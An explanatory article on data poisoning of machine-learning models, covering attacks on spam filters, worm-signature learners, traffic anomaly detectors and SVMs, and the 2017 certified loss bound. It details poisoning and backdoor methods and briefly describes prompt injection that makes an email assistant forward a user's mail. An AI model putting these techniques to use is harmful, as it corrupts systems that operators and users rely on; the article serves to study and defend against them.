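# Data poisoning attacks on learned models and certified defences against them

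## Background: learning from data that strangers supply

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts a learned model by placing false examples in its training data. The attacker does not have to break into anything, because organisations train models on product reviews, insurance claims, users' complaints and web pages, most of which come from people they do not know. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker may need only a user account to reach such a system.

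Spam filters show the problem clearly. A learned filter is trained on emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail (which spam researchers call "ham"). Software works out which words are typical of each category and uses them to classify new mail. Because spam changes, the operator retrains the filter about once a week on the mail that has arrived since the last training. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, based a study of the open-source filter SpamBayes on what they called the contamination assumption: an attacker can get some messages into the training set, because the set consists of messages that people send.

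Many spam filters also learn from the emails that users mark as "spam" or "not spam", and attackers can submit these labels too. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how the more advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of their own spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

### How a linear classifier learns

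A spam filter is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The input must first be converted to numbers. A simple way is to write 1 for each word in a vocabulary that occurs in the email and 0 for each that does not. The resulting list is the email's feature vector, x. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each email is a point in a space of 50,000 dimensions. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for ham (legitimate email).

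A linear classifier has a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature. To classify an email, the software adds up the weights of the words that occur in it, a sum written ⟨θ, x⟩, and labels the email "spam" if the total is positive and "ham" if it is negative. A constant term usually shifts the threshold, which is equivalent to adding a feature that always equals 1. The weights define a flat boundary through the space of emails, with those classified as spam on one side and those classified as ham on the other.

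Training is the search for good weights, and it needs a measure of how bad a given θ is. The support vector machine, or SVM, the classifier in much of the early research on poisoning, uses the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

Suppose "cheap" has weight 1.5 and "meeting" has weight −1. An email whose only weighted word is "cheap" scores 1.5. If its label is spam, the loss is zero, because the score is far enough on the right side. An email with both words scores 0.5. If its label is spam, the answer is correct, but the loss is still 0.5 because the score is only just on the right side. If someone relabels it as ham, the loss rises to 1.5. The loss has no upper limit, so an email that scores 40 and is labelled ham adds 41 to the total, as much as dozens of ordinary mistakes.

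Training then looks for the θ with the smallest average loss over all the training emails. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that many boundaries may separate the two classes, and that an SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. When no boundary separates the classes cleanly, the SVM minimises ½‖θ‖² + C × (the sum of the hinge losses), where a smaller ‖θ‖ means a wider margin and the constant C sets how much weight the losses get relative to the margin's width.

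The attacker can influence the model because every training example enters the sum, including the false ones, and the minimisation treats them all alike. An example far on the wrong side of the boundary adds so much loss that moving the boundary towards it can reduce the total, even though the loss on honest emails rises. Steinhardt and colleagues note that, without some defence, even a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily.

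A mail filter is judged by its test error, the share of new emails it gets wrong. Its training error, measured on mail that people have already sorted, is only a guide to the test error. A model with enough freedom can fit its training examples almost perfectly and do badly on anything else, which is called overfitting. Wide margins generally help against it. But inferring test error from training error requires what Biggio and colleagues call stationarity, the assumption that the training data and the later data come from the same distribution. A poisoner breaks this assumption, so the filter may fit the poisoned training set well and still fail on new mail.

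The average hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, because whenever the classifier gets an email wrong, y⟨θ, x⟩ is zero or less and the hinge loss is at least 1. A proof that the average loss on new emails stays below 0.1 is therefore also a proof that the filter misjudges fewer than one in ten of them.

### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, divides attacks first by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training. Two other attacks that are easily confused with it do not interfere with training.

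In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model. In an example from Biggio and colleagues, a filter has learned that "cheap" suggests spam, so the spammer writes "che4p". The misspelling has no weight in the model, so the message's spam score drops and it gets through. The model's parameters θ don't change, and other messages are classified as before. The usual fix is to retrain on the new spam so that "che4p" acquires a weight, but retraining on new messages also gives attackers an opportunity to poison the training data. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, against Gmail's filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, all involved systems that kept learning from new data after their release.

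The other attack, indirect prompt injection, came with language models. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a person who controls a web page or email that the model will read can hide instructions there. Vassilev and colleagues describe a planted instruction that makes an assistant built into an email program forward the user's mail to the attacker. Deleting the planted email before the assistant reads it stops the attack. A poisoned model is harder to fix, because deleting the false examples after training has no effect until someone retrains the model.

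The word "poisoning" is also used for attacks that fall outside data poisoning. "Knowledge base poisoning" means planting documents in a database that a language model consults when it answers. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as prompt injection, which is reasonable because the model's parameters never change. "Model poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with the parameters directly, also falls outside data poisoning.

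### The parts of a threat model

A claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the attacker. This specification, called a threat model, covers what the attacker can change and how much of it, what they know, and what they want.

An attacker may be able to add, relabel, alter or delete training examples. Adding them is the easiest, because most systems accept new examples from outsiders. The Gmail spammers relabelled examples with the "not spam" button; researchers call an attack that changes only labels label flipping. Other attacks alter an example's content. In a clean-label attack, the attacker has no control over the labels and makes changes too slight to affect them. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a scanning platform but antivirus software or another outside process assigns the label. Deletion gets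 less attention. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as inserting and modifying samples and do not mention removal, perhaps because a stranger can rarely remove anything. But an organisation that supplies its own records for training can leave some out.

Some threat models specify these powers in detail. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write any text in the body of an email but not choose its headers, and they assumed that every attack email would be labelled "spam" in the training set. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker only add data, reasoning that changing existing data would require compromising the system. That assumption is reasonable for a public website, but less so where the supplier of the data stands to gain from an attack.

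The poisoning budget limits how much poisoned data the attacker can supply. Steinhardt and colleagues model poisoning as a game in which the attacker sees n clean examples and adds εn examples of any kind, and the defender then trains on the mixture and incurs the resulting test loss. With 10,000 clean emails and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 300. Here ε is a fraction of the clean data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, instead states the budget as a percentage of the whole training set. The two figures differ noticeably when the budget is large. For example, ε = 0.3 means 3,000 false emails among 13,000, or 23 per cent. The survey classes budgets up to 10 per cent as small and budgets up to 30 per cent as medium, but these thresholds are high for a mail service with millions of users.

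Biggio and colleagues list five kinds of knowledge an attacker might have: the training data, how the system turns emails into features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights, and feedback from the running classifier. An attack made with full knowledge is called white-box, and one made with little or none is called black-box. Most real attackers are somewhere in between.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes the attacker's aim in terms of the inputs where the attacker wants the model to fail and those where the attacker wants it to keep working.

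In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model fail on every input. Someone poisoning a spam filter, for example, wants it to mark so much legitimate mail as spam that the user turns it off. Vassilev and colleagues observe that routine monitoring of a model's accuracy will usually reveal a successful attack of this kind.

A targeted attack aims at one input or a chosen few. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff names. After the customer's spam filter is next retrained, the bid looks like spam to it. Other mail may arrive much as before, so a check of overall accuracy can easily miss the damage.

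A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. A spammer might get messages containing an odd string of characters into the training set, labelled as legitimate, so that any later spam with that string passes the filter. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attacker must control part of the training data and also put the trigger into the inputs when the model is used. The advantage for the attacker is that the model behaves normally for everyone else, including the people who test it.

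(Older papers use some of these words differently. For Nelson and colleagues an "availability" attack is any that blocks legitimate mail, so they class the contractor's trick as a targeted availability attack. Here "availability" always means damage across all inputs.)

### Why analysts assume a well-informed attacker

The attacker in the game above has seen the clean data and knows the defender's algorithm, but no spammer has read every inbox that Gmail trains on. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, and they concede that poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic.

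The case for assuming that an attacker knows the system comes from cryptography. It is usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrets leak, and Steinhardt and colleagues add that a determined attacker can often reconstruct a system's details from outside. The attacker may not even need those details. In a transfer attack, the attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, works out poison against the surrogate and uses it on the real target. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks carry over with high probability under fairly mild conditions, and that most black-box poisoning so far has used this method.

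A defender who makes pessimistic assumptions about the attacker may spend effort or give up accuracy to stop an attack that nobody could carry out. Overestimating the attacker still seems better than underestimating them when judging whether a defence is reliable, because a defence that looks good only against an ignorant attacker may fail as soon as the attacker learns something.

### Surviving attacks and proving a limit

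Researchers usually evaluate a defence by attacking it. They take a clean dataset, add poison by each published method, train with the defence and measure the test error. If the error stays low, the defence has withstood the known attacks.

Many defences against evasion, a related kind of attack, have failed. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically against each one. Poisoning gives attackers at least as much room to devise new attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that success against a known set of attacks cannot show that a defence will hold against a new one. Yet most defences in use rest on such evidence, and Vassilev and colleagues describe many of the advances in the field as empirical, adopted because they seem to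 work.

A certified defence comes with a mathematical limit on the harm that any attack of a stated size can do. Let D be the set of poisoned examples and θ̂ the model trained with the defence in place. The certificate gives an upper bound on the largest test loss of θ̂ over every permitted choice of D. An experiment with a particular attack tries only one D, so it gives a lower bound on that loss. If the two bounds are close, the defender knows the worst-case loss under that threat model fairly precisely. If they are far apart, either there is a stronger attack that nobody has found or the proof is too cautious.

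A certificate also mostly removes the need to argue about what the attacker knows, because it covers every permitted poison set, and an ignorant attacker has to choose from the same sets as a well-informed one. But it applies only within its threat model. A limit proved for 3 per cent of added emails gives no assurance about 6 per cent, or about an attacker who deletes emails. A limit can also be true but too weak to be useful, such as a guarantee that a two-way classifier errs on at most 60 per cent of inputs, when random guessing would err on about half.

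Certificates come in two kinds. A loss bound, such as the one Steinhardt and colleagues derived in 2017, is an upper limit on the model's average loss under any attack within the budget. A per-prediction certificate is a proof that the prediction on a given input stays the same under any such attack. Researchers obtained certificates of this second kind from 2020 onwards by combining the votes of many models.

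## 2006 to 2017: the first attacks on training data

The first attacks on training data targeted particular kinds of security software, and each exploited the specific rule by which that software learned. A more general method from 2012 uses calculus to work out a harmful training example. It was designed for support vector machines, but the idea extends to most models that learn by minimising a loss.

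### Worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. In the mid-2000s researchers were building systems to collect samples of a new worm and derive a signature, a set of byte strings that a filter could use to recognise and block further copies. One such system, Polygraph, included a learner that built its signature from every string that occurred in all the worm samples collected so far. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how a worm's author could exploit this rule.

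A worm needs certain bytes to exploit the flaw in its target, but its author can fill the rest of the message with anything. If all the early copies carry the same 400 useless strings, the learner cannot distinguish these from the necessary ones and puts all 400 into the signature. The author then leaves one out. The new copies no longer match the signature, so they all get through until the learner collects one and removes the missing string from the signature. The author then leaves out another, and so on, so the filter is useless until the learner has processed 400 samples.

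A second version of the attack saves the author from having to watch for new signatures. Each copy of the worm includes each of α useless strings with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of the strings will have turned up in every sample by chance, and these stay in the signature. A new copy gets through if it lacks any of them, so the expected share of copies that the filter misses is

F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

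With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the filter still misses about 52 per cent of copies after 200 samples. Newsome and colleagues tested this with a real exploit against a web server. They hid the 400 strings in 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway, and the measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

They also modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, assuming that the learner monitored 1,000 network addresses and that every new signature reached every filter instantly. A worm that only varied its appearance infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5 per cent, before the learner had a correct signature. A worm that also carried the useless strings and dropped them one at a time infected 330,000.

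Every training sample in these attacks was a real worm with the correct label. An earlier attack on Polygraph, by Perdisci and colleagues, depended on getting harmless traffic into the pool of worm samples. A reliable check on the labels would stop that earlier attack, but not these, which put useless strings inside real worms.

Polygraph's other main learner, a Bayesian one, scored each string by how much more often it occurred in worms than in normal traffic. The useless strings did not work against it, but another attack did. The worm's author picks strings that occur together in a small share of normal requests and puts a random selection of them in each worm. The normal requests that contain the whole set can then score higher than the worms. The operator must either block those requests or let every worm through.

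### Spam filters

Many spam filters used similar Bayesian methods to score words. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). This lowered the filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a stronger version on SpamBayes. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam, and the next round of training raises the spam score of every word in them.

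SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word:

share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of ham containing it)

In a mailbox of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a word that occurs in 2 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones has a raw score of 0.09, which is strong evidence of legitimate mail. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word and are labelled as spam raises its score to 0.83, because it now occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam emails. The same attack raises the score of a more common word, found in 50 spam and 500 legitimate emails, from 0.09 to only 0.23. The attack does most of its harm through less common words, which often identify a person's real correspondence.

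The experiments used a mailbox of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's archive. With 101 attack emails, about 1 per cent of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. These attack emails used a list of 90,000 words taken from Usenet discussion groups. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

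The 1 per cent figure somewhat understates how much data the attack needed, because the attack emails were enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that when these emails made up 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original mailbox. A defender who counted words would have noticed the attack at once.

The contractor's attack on a rival's bid needs fewer words, because it uses only those likely to occur in the bid. In tests on 20 target emails, an attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30 per cent of each target's words changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets.

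### Network traffic

Anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like, without labelled examples of attacks, and raise an alarm when something departs from it. An attacker can therefore try to change what the detector learns as normal before the real attack begins.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned the training data of an anomaly detector, using traffic data from Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The traffic volumes on all the links at one moment form a point in a high-dimensional space, and on an ordinary day these points lie close to a flat surface with only four dimensions. The detector raises an alarm when a new point lies too far from this surface.

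The attacker controls one node and plans to flood a target from it. For a week before the flood, the attacker adds varying amounts of junk traffic along the same route. The variation tilts the surface towards that route, so the later flood lies closer to the surface. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding 10 per cent to the average traffic on the poisoned links raised this to 24 per cent. A slower attack, called "Boiling Frog", increased the traffic by 5 per cent a week and had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after three weeks.

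Adding dimensions to the surface did not help. The following year, the group's *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a defence that replaced PCA with a method less affected by extreme measurements. Researchers still study attacks on detectors of this general kind. For example, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examined tools that detect when malware has changed from a classifier's training samples.

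### A hundred points on a line

The word scores and traffic surfaces above each had a different weakness. A classifier that minimises hinge loss has a simpler one, which a small dataset is enough to show.

In a simple example, the clean data has 100 points with a single feature, x. Fifty points are at x = +1 with the label +, and the other fifty are at x = −1 with the label −. The classifier has one weight, θ, and no constant term, so it predicts + when θx is positive. Any positive θ classifies all the points correctly, and θ = 1 also brings the hinge loss to zero.

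The attacker now adds ten points at x = −12 with the label +, a poisoning budget of ε = 0.1. For each clean point yx = 1, so its loss is max(0, 1 − θ). For each poisoned point yx = −12, so its loss is max(0, 1 + 12θ). The total loss, divided by the number of clean points, is

max(0, 1 − θ) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 + 12θ)

| θ | Loss from clean points | Loss from poisoned points | Total | Clean points misclassified |
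| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1/12 | 1.083 | 0 | 1.083 | all 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | no decision (every score is 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | none |

The total is smallest at θ = −1/12. Below that value, the poisoned points contribute nothing, so the total falls as θ rises. Between −1/12 and 1, each unit increase in θ lowers the clean points' contribution by 1 and raises the poisoned points' contribution by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the total rises. Above 1, the clean points' contribution can't fall any further, so the total keeps rising.

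At θ = −1/12 the classifier misclassifies all 100 clean points and correctly classifies all ten poisoned points, whereas θ = 1 would make only ten errors. The training procedure has still worked correctly, because its task is to minimise hinge loss. Adding the margin term of a full SVM, ½θ², does not change this outcome. The term has zero slope at θ = 0, where the total hinge loss increases with θ, so the best θ is negative for every positive value of the constant C.

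If k points are added at x = −d, they reverse the classifier when k × d exceeds 100. Nine points at −11 leave θ at 1, because 9 × 11 is only 99. A single point at −101 is enough to reverse it, which illustrates the remark by Steinhardt and colleagues that one point can ruin an undefended model. The obvious remedy is to discard points that lie too far out, and the 2017 bound gives a limit on what an attacker can then do to this dataset.

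### Climbing the validation loss

An attacker can easily see where to put a poisoned example when the data lie on a line. The choice is harder for an image with hundreds of pixels, because the example can be moved in hundreds of directions and each choice shifts the boundary a little. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave a procedure for finding a good position in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and can draw more examples from the same source as a validation set for measuring the damage.

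The attacker first copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label. In a classifier that separates handwritten 7s from 1s, this might be a 7 labelled "1". The attacker trains the SVM on the clean data plus this example and measures its hinge loss on the validation set:

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here x_c is the poisoned example, f is the score from the SVM trained on data that includes x_c, and the sum runs over the validation examples. The attacker moves x_c to increase L.

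Moving x_c changes L only by changing the trained SVM, so the attacker has to know how the trained SVM changes as x_c moves. Altering each pixel slightly and retraining every time would take hundreds of training runs for a single step. Biggio and colleagues avoided this by using the structure of the SVM's solution. Its weights are a sum over the training examples, θ = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼxⱼ, where αⱼ measures how much example j contributes. The value of α is 0 for examples safely beyond the margin, C (the maximum) for examples that violate the margin, and somewhere in between for examples exactly on it.

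Every example on the margin satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1, and the solution also satisfies Σⱼ αⱼyⱼ = 0. If x_c moves so slightly that no example changes group, these equations still hold. Differentiating them gives linear equations for the changes in the α values of the margin examples and in the constant term b. There are as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve them, and substituting the result into L gives the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest.

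The attacker moves x_c a short distance in that direction, updates the SVM and repeats the calculation. The search stops when a step adds little loss. With a linear classifier, the loss can keep growing as the point moves away, as it does on the line, so the researchers also confined the point to a limited region.

This is a hill-climbing method, so it may stop at a local maximum. It can also fail at the start if the first example is too close to the rest of its new class, because its α may drop to zero, and then moving it has no effect. But the calculation needs only the inner products between examples, so it also works for SVMs with curved boundaries. It also produces an actual image, so the attacker doesn't have to convert a point in an abstract space back into one.

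The researchers tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear SVMs to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0, using 100 training digits and 500 validation digits each time, and measured the error on about 2,000 test digits per class. In the runs they showed, a single poisoned digit raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent.

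Each run began with an ordinary mislabelled digit, and the search did much more damage than the wrong label alone. The finished images look like blends of the two classes. The foot of the 7 straightens towards a 1, and the lower part of the 9 becomes rounder, like an 8.

A training set of 100 digits is small, and one example has less influence among thousands. When the researchers added more poisoned digits, the error rose steadily but varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to the small samples. They also acknowledged two practical obstacles. The attacker must control the label, which a spammer often cannot do when users label the emails. A spammer who has calculated the ideal feature values must also write an email that produces them.

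### Changing labels only

An attacker who can change labels but not contents has to choose which labels to change. In the example on the line, relabelling is a weak attack because each relabelled point has yx = −1 and can offset only one honest point. The attacker therefore has to relabel more than 50 of the 100 points to reverse the classifier. Real examples differ in how much they influence the model, and a wrong label does more harm on an influential one.

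Testing every possible set of label flips to find the most damaging one is infeasible, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100 and each would require a training run. In 2012 Xiao and colleagues published an optimised method for choosing which labels to flip when attacking an SVM. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, report that it reduced accuracy significantly but needed a lot of computation. They also describe a later method by Paudice and colleagues, which uses shortcuts to save computation. It multiplied the classification error by 6.0 on MNIST, 4.5 on a set of spam emails and 2.8 on a set of breast cancer records, with an attacker who knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm.

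### One optimisation inside another

The SVM attack and the label-flipping attacks are versions of the same mathematical problem, which Mei and Zhu set out in general form in 2015. With D_c for the clean data and D_p for the poisoned data, the attacker wants to

maximise over D_p the validation loss of θ̂,
where θ̂ minimises the training loss on D_c ∪ D_p.

This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. The attacker chooses the data D_p in the outer problem, and training sets the weights θ̂ in the inner one. The attacker can change θ̂ only through D_p, and must train the model again to find the θ̂ that each candidate D_p produces. Even when the inner problem is easy, as it is for an SVM, the outer one usually has many local maxima.

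An attacker can avoid this by replacing the inner problem with a condition that its solution must satisfy. The gradient of a smooth training loss is zero at its minimum. When the attacker moves a training example, θ̂ must shift to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating that condition gives the shift. The 2012 attack used the corresponding conditions for the SVM.

Koh and Liang took the idea further in 2017 with influence functions, a tool that statisticians had developed to estimate how much a single observation affects a result. Suppose a model has weights θ̂, and someone adds one more training example. The weights then change by approximately

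−H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the new example's loss at θ̂, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. H describes how sharply that loss curves upwards around θ̂. If it curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place and the newcomer moves them little. No retraining is necessary. To estimate the effect on a test example, the attacker multiplies this change by the gradient of that example's loss. A similar formula gives the effect of altering an example that is already in the training set.

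The hundred points on the line can show how good the estimate is. This example uses the squared loss ½(1 − yθx)² instead of hinge loss, because hinge loss consists of straight pieces and has no curvature. The clean data again give θ = 1, and H = 100. An added point at x = −2 with the label + has a gradient of 6 at θ = 1, so the formula predicts a change of −0.06, to θ = 0.94. Retraining gives 0.942. If the added point is at x = −12 instead, its gradient is 156, and the formula predicts θ = −0.56, a completely reversed classifier. Retraining gives 0.36, which still classifies every clean point correctly. The prediction is wrong because the formula leaves out the curvature that the new point adds, which is large in this case. An attacker who relies on influence functions therefore does best to move in small steps and retrain occasionally.

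For a model with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries. Koh and Liang used approximations that avoid writing it out, which made the method practical for larger models. They presented it mainly as a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it, but an attacker can use the same calculation to choose which examples to alter. As Steinhardt and colleagues note, Koh and Liang's attack on dog and fish photographs targeted particular test images, whereas the 2012 attack raised the overall error.

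### Defences and the attacks they had met

Researchers developed defences alongside the attacks and tested them on the attacks they knew. Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, which trains a filter on 20 emails, retrains it with one suspect email added, and compares the results on 50 others. When repeated over five samples, this test caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against the contractor's attack because that attack targets an email that has not yet arrived and has little effect on how the filter classifies existing ones.

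The test can also miss poisoned points that do harm only in combination. In the example of points on a line, a classifier trained on 20 clean points and one poisoned point at x = −12 keeps θ at 1, because 12 is less than 20, so the poisoned point appears harmless. Each of the ten poisoned points would pass the test in the same way, but together they reverse the classifier.

A second defence from the same paper adjusted the filter's thresholds to fit the scores in its training data. It stopped the dictionary attack from sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. But even when attack emails made up only 1 per cent of the training set, the filter classed almost all spam as "unsure", so the user had to sort it by hand.

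In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues describe this pattern as a reactive arms race, in which each side responds only after the other has moved. They recommend that designers simulate likely attacks before releasing a system. The gradient method made these simulated attacks much stronger, but it could not establish the worst case, because the search can stop at a local maximum and miss a more damaging attack. The 2012 method also placed its poisoned points one at a time, and its designers acknowledged that moving them all together might do more harm.

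In 1993, Kearns and Li bounded the error that an adversary could cause by controlling a given fraction of the training set, but their result is abstract and gives no figure for a particular SVM on a particular dataset. Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) came closer to a concrete guarantee. It studied a detector that raises an alarm when traffic lies too far from the average of what it has seen. An attacker could poison this detector effectively if there were no further constraints, but under suitable ones, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, the paper proved a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues found that few of the defences proposed for classifiers had been tested against a determined attacker.

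## 2017: an upper bound on the damage any attack can do

Steinhardt and colleagues computed their loss bound separately for each combination of classifier, dataset and filter. They replaced the attacker's bilevel problem, which they could not solve exactly, with one that a computer can solve and whose answer, apart from two approximations, is at least as large.

### The game with a filter

The game is the same as before, with a filter added. After the attacker adds a set D_p of εn examples to the n clean ones, D_c, the defender sanitises the mixture by deleting every example outside a feasible set F, and trains on the rest:

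θ̂ = the θ that minimises L(θ; (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F)

Here L(θ; S) is the sum of the hinge losses over the examples in S. The search covers only weight vectors of length at most ρ. The test loss of θ̂ is its average hinge loss on new inputs from the same distribution as the clean data.

Steinhardt and colleagues analysed two filters. Both use the class centres, which are the average feature vectors of the two classes. Write μ_y for the centre of the class with label y and μ_−y for the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an example if it lies within a set distance of the centre of the class it claims to belong to:

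‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab filter looks only at the line through the two centres and limits how far the example may lie from its own centre along that line:

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

The defender chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y, for example so that the filter removes 30 per cent of the data.

The sphere filter alone is weak when there are many features. Suppose images have 784 pixels that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean image then lies about 28 units from its class centre (the square root of 784), so the filter's radius has to be about 28 to let it through. An attacker can place a poisoned image all 28 units away in a single direction, towards the other class, even though clean images vary by only about 1 in that direction. The slab filter limits distance in this direction but not in the others, so the two filters work better together.

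In the example of a hundred points on a line, the centres are at +1 and −1. A sphere filter of radius 1.5 keeps points labelled + between −0.5 and 2.5, and points labelled − between −2.5 and 0.5. In one dimension the slab filter is equivalent to the sphere filter, and a threshold of s = 3 gives the same intervals because the centres are 2 apart.

These definitions use the true class centres, which no real defender knows, so the filters are oracle defences. Steinhardt and colleagues studied oracles because if an attacker can beat a defender who knows the true centres, a real defender has reason to worry. Oracles are also easier to analyse, since the attacker cannot change their feasible sets. The same is true of some usable filters, such as a rule that admits only documents made up of words from an approved list.

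### From test loss to training loss

The quantity to limit is the test loss of θ̂ under the worst permitted D_p. The derivation changes it in three steps.

| Step | Status | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data | Approximation | The model overfits |
| Add the losses of the poisoned examples that pass the filter | True inequality | The result may be much too high |
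| Assume that the defender trained on all the clean data, including the part that the filter deletes | Approximation | The filter deletes useful clean data |

An attacker who has seen the training set might look for poison that keeps the loss on those particular examples low while ruining the model's performance on new ones. The limit ρ on the length of θ guards against this. Steinhardt and colleagues cite a theorem by Kakade and colleagues (2009), which states that, with probability 1 − δ, the clean training loss and the test loss differ by at most

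ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n))

where R is the greatest length that a feature vector can have. The theorem covers every permitted θ at once, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing the poison after seeing the data. But the allowance can be large. With ρR = 5 and 10,000 clean examples, it comes to 0.18 at 99 per cent confidence, and it takes a million examples to bring it down to 0.018. Choosing a smaller ρ shrinks the allowance but may stop the model from fitting honest data. On the hundred points, ρ = 0.5 would leave a clean loss of at least 0.5 with no attack at all.

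Adding the poisoned examples' losses keeps the upper bound valid, because hinge loss is never negative and so the sum cannot shrink. The total is still divided by n, the number of clean examples, so the clean examples still contribute their average loss. If the model fits the poisoned examples well, the added losses are small and loosen the bound only slightly. Otherwise they are large, and the bound overstates the harm to honest users.

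The remaining approximation ignores the effect of deleting clean data. Suppose that a few legitimate emails are long newsletters, far from the centre of their class. A strict filter deletes them, so the model never learns to recognise them and may misclassify every newsletter. The derivation replaces θ̂ with θ̃, the model the defender would have obtained by training on all the clean data plus the poison that passes the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues expect the difference to be small if the filter is not too aggressive. Any error makes the bound too low, however, because θ̃ minimises the sum that the bound measures and θ̂ can at best equal that minimum. A filter that removes 30 per cent of the data may be too aggressive, so an evaluator should check this step on each dataset.

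The result is the minimax loss:

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of [ min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ]

The maximum is taken only over poison inside F, because the filter would delete any poison outside it. The attacker may as well use the whole budget, since an extra example can never lower the smallest achievable total.

M is easier to handle than the bilevel problem because the attacker now tries to raise the same loss that the learner tries to lower, the loss on the mixture. This makes the problem a zero-sum game, a type that mathematicians have studied since the 1920s.

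### Letting the attacker move second

In the game that defines M, the attacker chooses the poison first and the defender then trains on the poisoned data. Computing M directly would still mean trying every poison set and retraining each time. Steinhardt and colleagues reversed the order: the defender commits to a θ, then the attacker chooses the worst poison for it. The attacker never does worse by moving second, so the value of the reversed game is at least M.

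The bound follows from two inequalities that hold for any θ and any poison set D. The lowest loss achievable on D_c ∪ D is at most the loss of θ on D_c ∪ D, which is at most the loss of θ under the worst poison set. The first quantity does not depend on θ and the last does not depend on D, so the inequality between them still holds when the attacker chooses D to maximize the first and the defender chooses θ to minimize the last.

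With θ fixed, the attacker's problem becomes easy. The poisoned examples no longer influence the model, so each adds its own loss independently of the others. The attacker finds the feasible example with the highest loss and submits εn copies of it. The total, divided by n, is

U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε × (the largest loss of any example in F)

U(θ) is at least M for every permitted θ, so a defender can check a certificate using only one θ, its clean loss, and its worst loss in F. A poor choice of θ weakens the certificate but does not make it false.

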